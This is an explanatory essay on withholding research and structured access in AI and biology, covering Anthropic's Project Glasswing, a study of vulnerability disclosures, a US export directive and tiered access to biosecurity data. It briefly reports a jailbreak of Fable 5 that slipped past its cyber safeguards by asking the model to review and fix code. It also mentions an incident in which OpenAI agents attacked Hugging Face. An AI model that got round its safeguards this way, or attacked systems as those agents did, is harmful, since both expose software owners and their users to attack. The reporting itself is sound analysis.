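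Competitors can also learn from other sources. When DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a technique, every other open-weight developer can use it, and so can OpenAI. Developers can also copy a closed model by training on its answers, a method called distillation, which withholding a paper does not prevent. Competitors could therefore catch up quickly even if a laboratory kept all its methods secret. To delay them, the laboratory would have to detect and block people who copy its outputs, or keep the model off the market.

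Measuring a rival's lag from a model's release date can also understate it. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it. A rival that matches such a model four months after its release may be ten months behind the laboratory that made it, unless the rival also tested its own model for as long. If companies keep more of their best models internal, as many of the researchers in those interviews expect, the actual lag could grow even if the lag between public releases stays short.

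Test scores measure a model's abilities only roughly. Developers can optimize models for well-known tests, and two models with the same score may perform very differently on long or unusual tasks. The four-month figure is good evidence that people will soon be able to download something close to today's best public models, but poor evidence of what would have happened if the laboratories had kept publishing.

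### What closure costs outside researchers

The laboratories' rivals can hire engineers to rediscover an unpublished method, but a university department usually can't. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" in which participation in the leading AI conferences increasingly depends on access to specialised hardware. Researchers at poorer universities, especially in the Global South, often have to work with older models or restricted free versions. Proprietary models also make experiments harder to repeat, because outside researchers can't rerun a test on the same model once the company has changed or withdrawn it.

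Withholding a model's weights hinders safety research, because researchers who study how a network represents information often need the weights to look inside it. In 2022, Meta's OPT-175B team complained that restricted access had held back work on bias, toxicity and robustness, and gave this as a reason to share their own model with researchers.

Defenders of closure can answer that some of these problems have other causes. A department that cannot afford to run a very large model gains little from being able to download it. Cottier thought that access through a company's interface was already enough for a large share of research on how models behave. Scientists who need weights can work on open-weight models that are only a few months behind. Releasing more weights would also create a risk, because people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

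The reply is weaker for the most dangerous abilities, which may appear first in models that outsiders cannot download or query. A finding about last year's open-weight model may not apply to those models.

Some researchers propose that laboratories publish their evidence but withhold the implementation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares AI laboratories with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes private but publish trial plans and data on side effects. An AI laboratory could publish how it tested a model and what it found without revealing how it trained the model. If a result was sensitive, the laboratory could announce it immediately, explain why the details were being delayed, and release them on a fixed date. Requirements would be light for exploratory work and apply in full to claims that inform decisions about deployment or regulation.

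The proposal depends on separating the two kinds of information, which has proved difficult. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking considerable control over what such evaluators could publish. They feared that findings might reveal trade secrets or that evaluators might take knowledge to rivals. Another person told Reuters that what a laboratory considers valuable property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risks.

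Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators are allowed to say whether the redactions were major. One source said that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed within a few days, so these terms may change again.

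When OpenAI lent GPT-2 to research partners in 2019, they had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. By contrast, a recent contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent, whether or not the information is dangerous.

Evaluators may also hold back without an explicit refusal, because they need the companies to invite them again. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report and suggested other changes. The two groups stood by their findings and said they had cut nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while writing and redacting the report, they had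 considered the risk of discouraging developers from letting outsiders investigate the next serious incident.

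## What happens when a dangerous model goes to defenders first?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by the company's account could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations, not the public, so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 mainly to study the risks, whereas Anthropic wanted defenders to use the delay. Because software flaws leave a public record, a researcher has since been able to check some of what the defenders did in that time.

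### How structured access works

Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described it as a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely while people still use the safe ones. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from bypassing those restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Preventing this is easier when the model runs on the developer's own computers.

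A developer can limit both who uses a model and what it will do for them. In June Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer it only to selected institutions, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). This approach lets a company earn money from a dangerous model before it trusts the public with the model's full capabilities, but only as long as nobody finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards.

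### Who got access, and how

Anthropic called the April programme Project Glasswing. Its twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also mentions more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that maintain critical software. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

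Anthropic described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but anyone who sees the text later can check that it hasn't changed. Breit's committee used dated manuscripts for a similar purpose in 1940.

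On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, across more than 15 countries. Anthropic says it chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

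By October organisations could apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
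| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An established security firm applying for Red Team access needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw, and must run background checks on its staff. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. It also keeps most users' data to look for misuse.

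OpenAI has its own vetted-access programmes, which it used in 2026 for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and GPT-Rosalind, one for the life sciences. In June it also restricted a general model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first gave a preview only to government-approved partners.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet people who want advanced help with biology. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic could build on drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material. Vetting in biology mainly lets legitimate researchers continue their work. Drug companies don't use their access to patch anything, so the head start for defenders is much less clear than in software.

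### Did the defenders find more flaws?

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London studied the first six months of Glasswing. He used the public list that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier and records when it appeared and whose product it affects. He added flaws that appeared only in China's national database, and used companies' acknowledgments and other sources to trace who had found each flaw. His data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026.

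He compared 13 organisations that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing later. It also barred Russian companies, but they make little difference to the results because the nine in his sample disclosed only ten flaws during the year he studied.

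His main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access + remainder

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm term accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a router maker. The month term accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm after it joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did.

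Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures more than doubled. For an average Glasswing firm, which had disclosed 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month. The table gives this and his other estimates as percentages.

| Comparison | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Same, leaving out Google | +100% |
| Same, leaving out the Linux Foundation | +139% |
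| Same, allowing Glasswing firms their own earlier trend | +99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | about +90% |
| Same as the first row, separating out the release of Opus 4.6 in February | +63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretending that Glasswing began a year earlier | −3% |

The last row is a check for false alarms, and −3% is too small to distinguish from zero. Statistical methods designed for small groups also supported the main result. Mosk looked for signs that China had started hiding flaws in April, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. He found that after the launch, Chinese firms published more of their own flaws and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products.

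The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Chinese firms also lacked access to Anthropic's ordinary models, so those models may account for part of the doubling. When Mosk adjusted for Opus 4.6, the effect he attributed to Mythos fell to 63%. That estimate may be too low, because the adjustment also removes the increase in March, when some partners already had Mythos.

The comparison with large firms outside China gives only 40%, which is borderline significant by the usual test. It covers only April and May, because any of those firms might have gained access in June. The gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in those months, at about 27% in April and 68% in May. Some of the 26 may have been among the organisations Anthropic did not name in April, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

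High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Mosk also considered whether the firms had just published a backlog, but the increase came from flaws that they had published within three months of registering them, which suggests new discoveries.

Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four a month per firm to 32, which is the clearest sign that Mythos was finding flaws. But reports from outsiders to the same firms tripled, and account for about two fifths of the total increase. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other organisations with access, including Anthropic. Others probably used public AI models, so Mythos may have contributed less than the doubling suggests.

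### Did anyone fix them?

Mosk checked whether the extra flaws had overwhelmed the programmers who repair them, using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software makers. Glasswing firms' repair times did not rise relative to those of other firms, and his estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that distribute versions of Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

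These measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed or disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted roughly 50 partners, and a bank may repair its internal software without telling the public. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many flaws have been found but not yet fixed or disclosed. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now hold defenders back more than finding them does.

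Mosk also cannot see how many flaws remain in the software or how many customers installed the patches, both of which affect whether people's computers became safer. His study shows that defenders found and disclosed more flaws without taking longer to fix known ones.

### Where the outside researchers went

Many software companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for outside researchers who report flaws. These researchers did not have Mythos, and those who searched Glasswing firms' software now had to compete with staff who had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for reporting at least one flaw in 2024.

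After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in software from other firms outside China, and were just as likely to remain active. Mosk concludes that they moved to software whose owners did not have the model. If so, firms without access also gained a little from Glasswing, because skilled people had more time for their products.

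The effect on any one person was small. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' software reported about one fewer flaw in it every two years. Their reports on those firms had already been gradually declining during 2025, so the launch may not explain all of the drop. The study did not measure income, and a researcher who stays active may still earn less.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

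Attackers also learn from each disclosure and can target customers who haven't installed the patch. Before Glasswing, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the firms' flaws by one month after publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

This apparently large gain in safety is mostly dilution. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of every 1,000 flaws a firm discloses (1.4%). If the firm discloses another 1,200 that nobody attacks, the share falls to about 0.6%, even though attackers still exploit 14 flaws. Mosk found a similar pattern in the real data, where Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

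Disclosing many more flaws did not lead to a visible rise in attacks. The data rule out a doubling in the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months, but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established". Security companies usually detect attacks on Chinese products months later, so he had very few early cases to compare with. When he compared with the 26 large firms outside China instead, the fall in the share exploited within one month was no longer statistically significant, but the fall in the share exploited within three months was.

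He also looked for signs that defenders had found particular flaws before attackers did. If so, there should have been fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them, but their number did not change. Attackers had probably found most of those months' zero-days before April, so any benefit would take longer to appear. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. This code could help attackers later, and he could follow most flaws for only a few months.

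### Unequal security between countries

Mosk compares Anthropic's rules to an export control, since they determine which countries' companies can use a powerful defensive tool. Chinese firms had their own models, but these were weaker. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4.

The harm also reaches people outside China, who use Lenovo laptops and TP-Link routers too. A flaw that Mythos could have found in one of these routers may stay unfixed because of which company made the device, and an attacker who takes over thousands of badly protected routers can use them against anyone.

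The case for excluding Chinese firms is also strong. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. A Chinese company with Mythos might therefore tell its government about flaws before they are fixed, and could look for more in American software. Anthropic could try to detect this, but it would have to rely on its own monitoring against a capable state. As a compromise, a trusted organisation could scan Chinese products and send the results to their makers, although the ministry would still learn of each flaw before most users had a patch.

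Inequality within a country matters too. The named launch partners already had some of the best security teams in the world, while small software makers had to wait. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) discussed a similar problem in research, which is how to give a wide range of institutions structured access without deepening existing inequalities. It recommended that developers agree on a standard procedure for granting access.

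### Who decides who is a defender?

Shevlane's scheme depends on somebody telling good users from bad ones, and in April Anthropic did this. It had reasons to start with companies like Apple and Microsoft, since one fix to their software can protect many people. But Anthropic also sells the model, Mythos Preview. Once the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Even a company that chooses honestly may be tempted to favour important customers in this position.

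The October rules are clearer and admit people the April programme left out, such as bounty hunters. They also favour those with formal credentials. A small testing firm without an industry listing or accreditation must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. A talented self-taught researcher can get only the lowest level of access. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. The cryptographers' voluntary review of 1981 let authors appeal to a separate committee.

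Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run such projects. A public body can choose readers by published criteria, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its access permits. But the government owned those secrets, and the permits took years to set up, while Anthropic had a few weeks. I think it was reasonable for the company to choose the first 50 users itself, but this becomes harder to justify as the programme grows and more businesses depend on access.

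### The June directive

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that overruled its choice of users by barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American officials had once treated cryptographers' talks in much the same way.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said that AI companies would have to consider how to establish where their users come from.

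The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said that the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, and that officials may have feared that a group linked to China would use it to reach Mythos. Officials have not confirmed either point.

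If Anthropic described the method accurately, it shows how hard it is to write safeguards for a dual-use ability. A programmer repairing her own company's software and a thief looking for a way into it can send the model the same request, and filters can't easily determine who owns the code. This is a good reason to vet people as well as prompts, though nationality is a poor test of intent, since the order barred a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

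Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. In the government's defence, Anthropic was judging the safety of its own product, and officials may have known things they could not publish. A small jailbreak can also be a step towards a more general one. But the argument took place in private over two weeks, so outsiders had little chance to judge who was right.

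Researchers responded with an open letter, and the industry criticised the order. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began regaining access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

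The episode is evidence for structured access, but also against relying on it too much. Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers at once, which Meta could not have done with LLaMA after the leak. But a hospital that builds its defences around a hosted model can suddenly lose it because of a dispute it has no part in. To guard against this, defenders need a second supplier or an open-weight model, even if it is weaker.

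### How long does the head start last?

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Counting from April, the first partners would have 8 to 14 months before such models became common. Attackers might get one sooner, since they need only one careless developer.

At least one rival appears to have caught up with some of the later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports cybersecurity test scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, though the two laboratories used different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 76.3%. Prices have also fallen, with Mythos 5.2 starting at $8 per million tokens read, about a third of what Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview.

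Defenders keep their head start if a rival developer matches the model but also vets its users, though they would lose it if an open-weight model of similar ability were released. Mosk reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. That is a rough guess, since Mythos was well ahead of the public American models of its time and may take longer to match.

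Defenders need much of that time. Before Glasswing, its members typically took around 110 days to fix a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days, according to Mosk's data. A four-month head start would therefore be barely long enough for flaws found on the first day, and too short for many found later. Anthropic has begun to give more attention to repairs. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

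The benefit can outlast the head start, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched, even once they have a better model. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD might have remained for such an attacker to find if Mythos had not found it first. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, and some old devices never receive updates. Defenders' early access may even make things worse for owners who don't install the patch, since the published fix shows attackers where to look.

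## How has biology handled results too dangerous to publish in full?

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos because the model ran on computers it controlled. In 2011 the American government's biosecurity advisers wanted similar control over who could read the details of two influenza papers, but no organisation was ready to hold those details or choose the readers. Within months the advisers reversed their position, and both papers appeared in full. In 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of AI-designed proteins without some of its data and code, which a non-profit holds and gives only to approved readers.

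### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

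The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board thought misuse could cause an unusually large catastrophe. It also wanted the government to create a way to give the full papers to people who needed them to protect public health.

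The law made it difficult to keep the details out of publication while still sharing them with laboratories that needed them. The research was unclassified, so under NSDD-189 the government could restrict it only by classifying it or by using a statute. Export-control law was one such statute, but the National Academies note that an agreement to limit publication can itself bring research under export controls. An American official might then have needed a licence to send the details to a flu laboratory in Indonesia or Egypt, where people were catching the virus.

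Giving only selected readers the full text also raised practical problems. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts to Geneva, including the researchers and the journals' editors. They concluded that nobody could set up a system for selective access quickly enough, and preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. That same year, *Nature* adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, later told the National Academies that nobody could say who would hold the missing text, which criteria a reader would have to meet, who would apply them, or how a university could keep the text confidential. He also said redaction would stop other scientists from checking the work and building on it.

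The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. Because there was no way to share the details selectively, it had to choose, in practice, between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm. They had also heard new evidence that the details could help countries monitor wild viruses, and argued that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely.

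Michael Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this outcome. The revisions may have changed some members' minds, so the reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong or that members reversed it only because there was no access system.

The Dutch government had more power than the NSABB. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, and granted one in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

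One journal did publish a redacted paper the next year. Scientists at California's public health department described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Federal researchers later found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence may have slowed that discovery, since fewer people could examine the claim. The National Academies report a similar argument about two earlier papers, on mousepox and on botulinum toxin in milk. Some scientists think both papers proved less useful for causing harm than they first seemed, and that nobody would have learned this if only a few people had read them.

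### Reviewing the research before the paper

American policy has since concentrated on earlier stages of research, because review at publication rarely stopped a paper from appearing. The National Academies counted six manuscripts that the NSABB reviewed between 2004 and 2017. They also cited a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors of life-science journals, of whom 11 had experience with biosecurity review and none had ever rejected a paper on those grounds. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, argued that journals lack the experience to judge such risks and that funding agencies should identify risky projects at the start.

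A policy issued on 29 March 2012, the first day of the NSABB's second meeting, required federal agencies to review projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins in any of seven kinds of experiment. If an agency found a serious risk, it had to agree on a plan with the researchers, which could set when and how widely they would report the results. The policy allowed limited distribution but did not create a body to run it. Critics told the National Academies that the list was too broad, because some work on listed pathogens is harmless, and too narrow, because some dangerous work involves none of them.

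In 2014 the government gave universities similar duties and stopped funding some experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It resumed funding in December 2017, with a special review of each risky proposal. In May 2024 the White House science office combined these rules in a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready. The term covers work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That summer, NIH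 suspended dozens of projects.

The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) already describes as rescinded. The office missed the deadline and had not issued a replacement by the start of 2026. Researchers whose projects the government had suspended therefore might not know what would allow them to resume work.

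The order controls who may do dangerous research with public money. It doesn't create a way to share a sensitive result with selected readers, so a board that received the two H5N1 papers today would face much the same problem as in 2011. It also has little effect on a company that designs proteins on its own computers without a federal grant.

### The protein study and its three tiers

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They tested this on computers and did not make the proteins.

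The team treated the weakness like a software flaw and told DNA companies and government officials about it in private. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then tested the problem more widely, told an international association of DNA companies about it in mid-2024, and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Wittmann estimated that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, which was most of the time before publication.

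Some experts the team consulted wanted everything public so that people could build defences, while others wanted almost nothing public. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, one of the study's authors, told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors may keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. When the paper reached *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details the authors had withheld.

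The team responded by asking of each piece of information whether publishing it would help an attacker who already had everything else that was public. This let them put back much of what they had left out of an early version in 2024. They gave the rest to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that also provides free screening software. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, another of the authors, described three tiers in the podcast, from least to most sensitive:

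1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught.
3. The code for the whole process.

Each tier would save an attacker more work than the one before. The team built its process from open-source tools, so withholding the material mainly hinders people who could not rebuild it themselves.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a relevant reason should get access, and that applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them respond. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material.

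According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement "in perpetuity". IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. *Science* accepted the paper on these terms. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

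The table compares the two cases on the questions Campbell raised, with funding added.

| | H5N1 papers, early 2012 | Protein study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the details? | No agreed holder | IBBIS, or a successor |
| Who may read them? | People with a public health need, not clearly defined | People with a relevant scientific purpose and, usually, an institution |
| Who decides? | Not settled | A committee of biosecurity experts |
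| What keeps readers from sharing them? | No agreed method | A signed agreement |
| Who pays? | Not settled | An endowment from the research team |

The protein study was also an easier case. DNA companies had a patch before the public heard of the problem, whereas no patch could protect people from a new flu virus. The protein researchers could publish their main finding without the sequences and code, but the details of the H5N1 work were much of what other flu researchers wanted. The protein researchers also had nearly two years to design the system, whereas the NSABB wanted one for H5N1 when two finished papers were already waiting at the journals.

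Some of Campbell's doubts still apply. A signed agreement makes a leak punishable but does not prevent it, and approved readers do sometimes leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Export law could also matter again, since files restricted to approved readers may not count as published. IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, because one of its staff is an author and the research team pays for the programme. A rejected applicant can reply to IBBIS, but the published descriptions mention no outside appeal.

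The published accounts also date from the scheme's launch and do not include the number of requests granted or refused. They show that authors, a journal and a non-profit can agree on such a system and pay for it. To judge its effect, outsiders would need to know how many people applied, how long they waited, why IBBIS refused some of them, and whether anyone used the material to improve screening. Even a count of refusals would not show how many attackers never applied.

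Screening software may also need further fixes. Diggans said in the podcast that the study's AI tools were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the tests every six months. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to the subject in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. If each round of testing produces sensitive files, IBBIS or a similar body will need a routine for handling them, because later teams can't spend two years negotiating each paper.

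### Developers who never submit a paper

*Science* could support the IBBIS scheme because the authors wanted to publish there. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that many people who build biological AI tools do not care about journals and have "completely sidestepped this entire process". They post models on their own websites, or release code and weights with a preprint (a paper put online before peer review), so anyone may have downloaded the model by the time an editor sees the paper.

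Gitter thought existing controlled-access repositories were a useful pattern for the few models that need them. But he wanted openness to remain the default, and he wanted developers to consider the risks long before releasing anything. He thought that in extreme cases they might decide not to do the research.

Reviewing one study at a time can also miss dangers that come from combining studies. A participant at the workshop gave the example of one study that explains how to get from A to B and a later one that explains how to get from B to C. Each may look harmless, so the second reviewer has to ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. A repository that holds only the second study can't help much if the first is public and the missing step is easy to guess.

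Participants also asked who would define a legitimate user and who would maintain a repository. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, said that academics and small start-ups could not afford such systems and that governments would have to help pay. She also wanted journals and private funders to adopt matching rules. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid a strict journal by choosing a lenient one, but it would not affect someone who needs neither a journal nor a grant.

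Several proposals in 2026 tried to answer the question about users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter access controls for riskier tools, and suggests criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and ways to verify their identity. Controlling access also gives the developer a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. OpenAI can do this with GPT-Rosalind, but IBBIS can't watch how someone uses a file after sending it to them.

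In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a system modeled on the rules that require banks to check their customers. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their own researchers and be responsible for vetting them. Model hosts would also screen outputs. They argue that filters alone cannot work well in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do.

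An institution probably knows its staff better than a distant committee does, and its approval could save each developer from running its own checks. But a university may have little experience judging security risks, and many legitimate researchers have no institution to vouch for them. The system would also do little to stop a trusted employee who wants to cause harm.

### Withholding the training data

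A developer can act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. The start-up EvolutionaryScale did this with ESM-3, which learned from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. The company excluded millions of viral sequences and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that the model stayed useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks involving viruses. This also made it less useful to researchers who use such models to develop vaccines. The company had not decided whether to exclude the same data from future models.

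Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can add knowledge the developer left out. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that third parties can further train a model built without virology data on data that is still online. One company's decision to leave out the data therefore has a limited effect while the data remain public, though it may still stop people who lack the skill to retrain a model.

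Some researchers therefore want to control the data as well. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write one such proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but anonymous users should not. The proposal would restrict only the small share of pathogen data that would add most to a model's dangerous abilities. Yassif also supports managed access, and notes that more than 100 scientists had signed an earlier statement on AI and biosecurity.

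In April, EBRC (2026), an American association of engineering biologists, asked the federal government to build infrastructure for managed access to biological data. In its memo, EBRC says that American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems, and that managed access could make most of the data easier to use while protecting the sensitive part. Easier use would give researchers a reason to join such a system even if they cared little about security.

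Access controls would work better for new data than for old, because people have already copied the public databases. This is a reason for caution in releasing new measurements of dangerous pathogens. In an outbreak, however, those may be the data vaccine developers need most urgently, and an access committee that takes two weeks to answer could do real harm.

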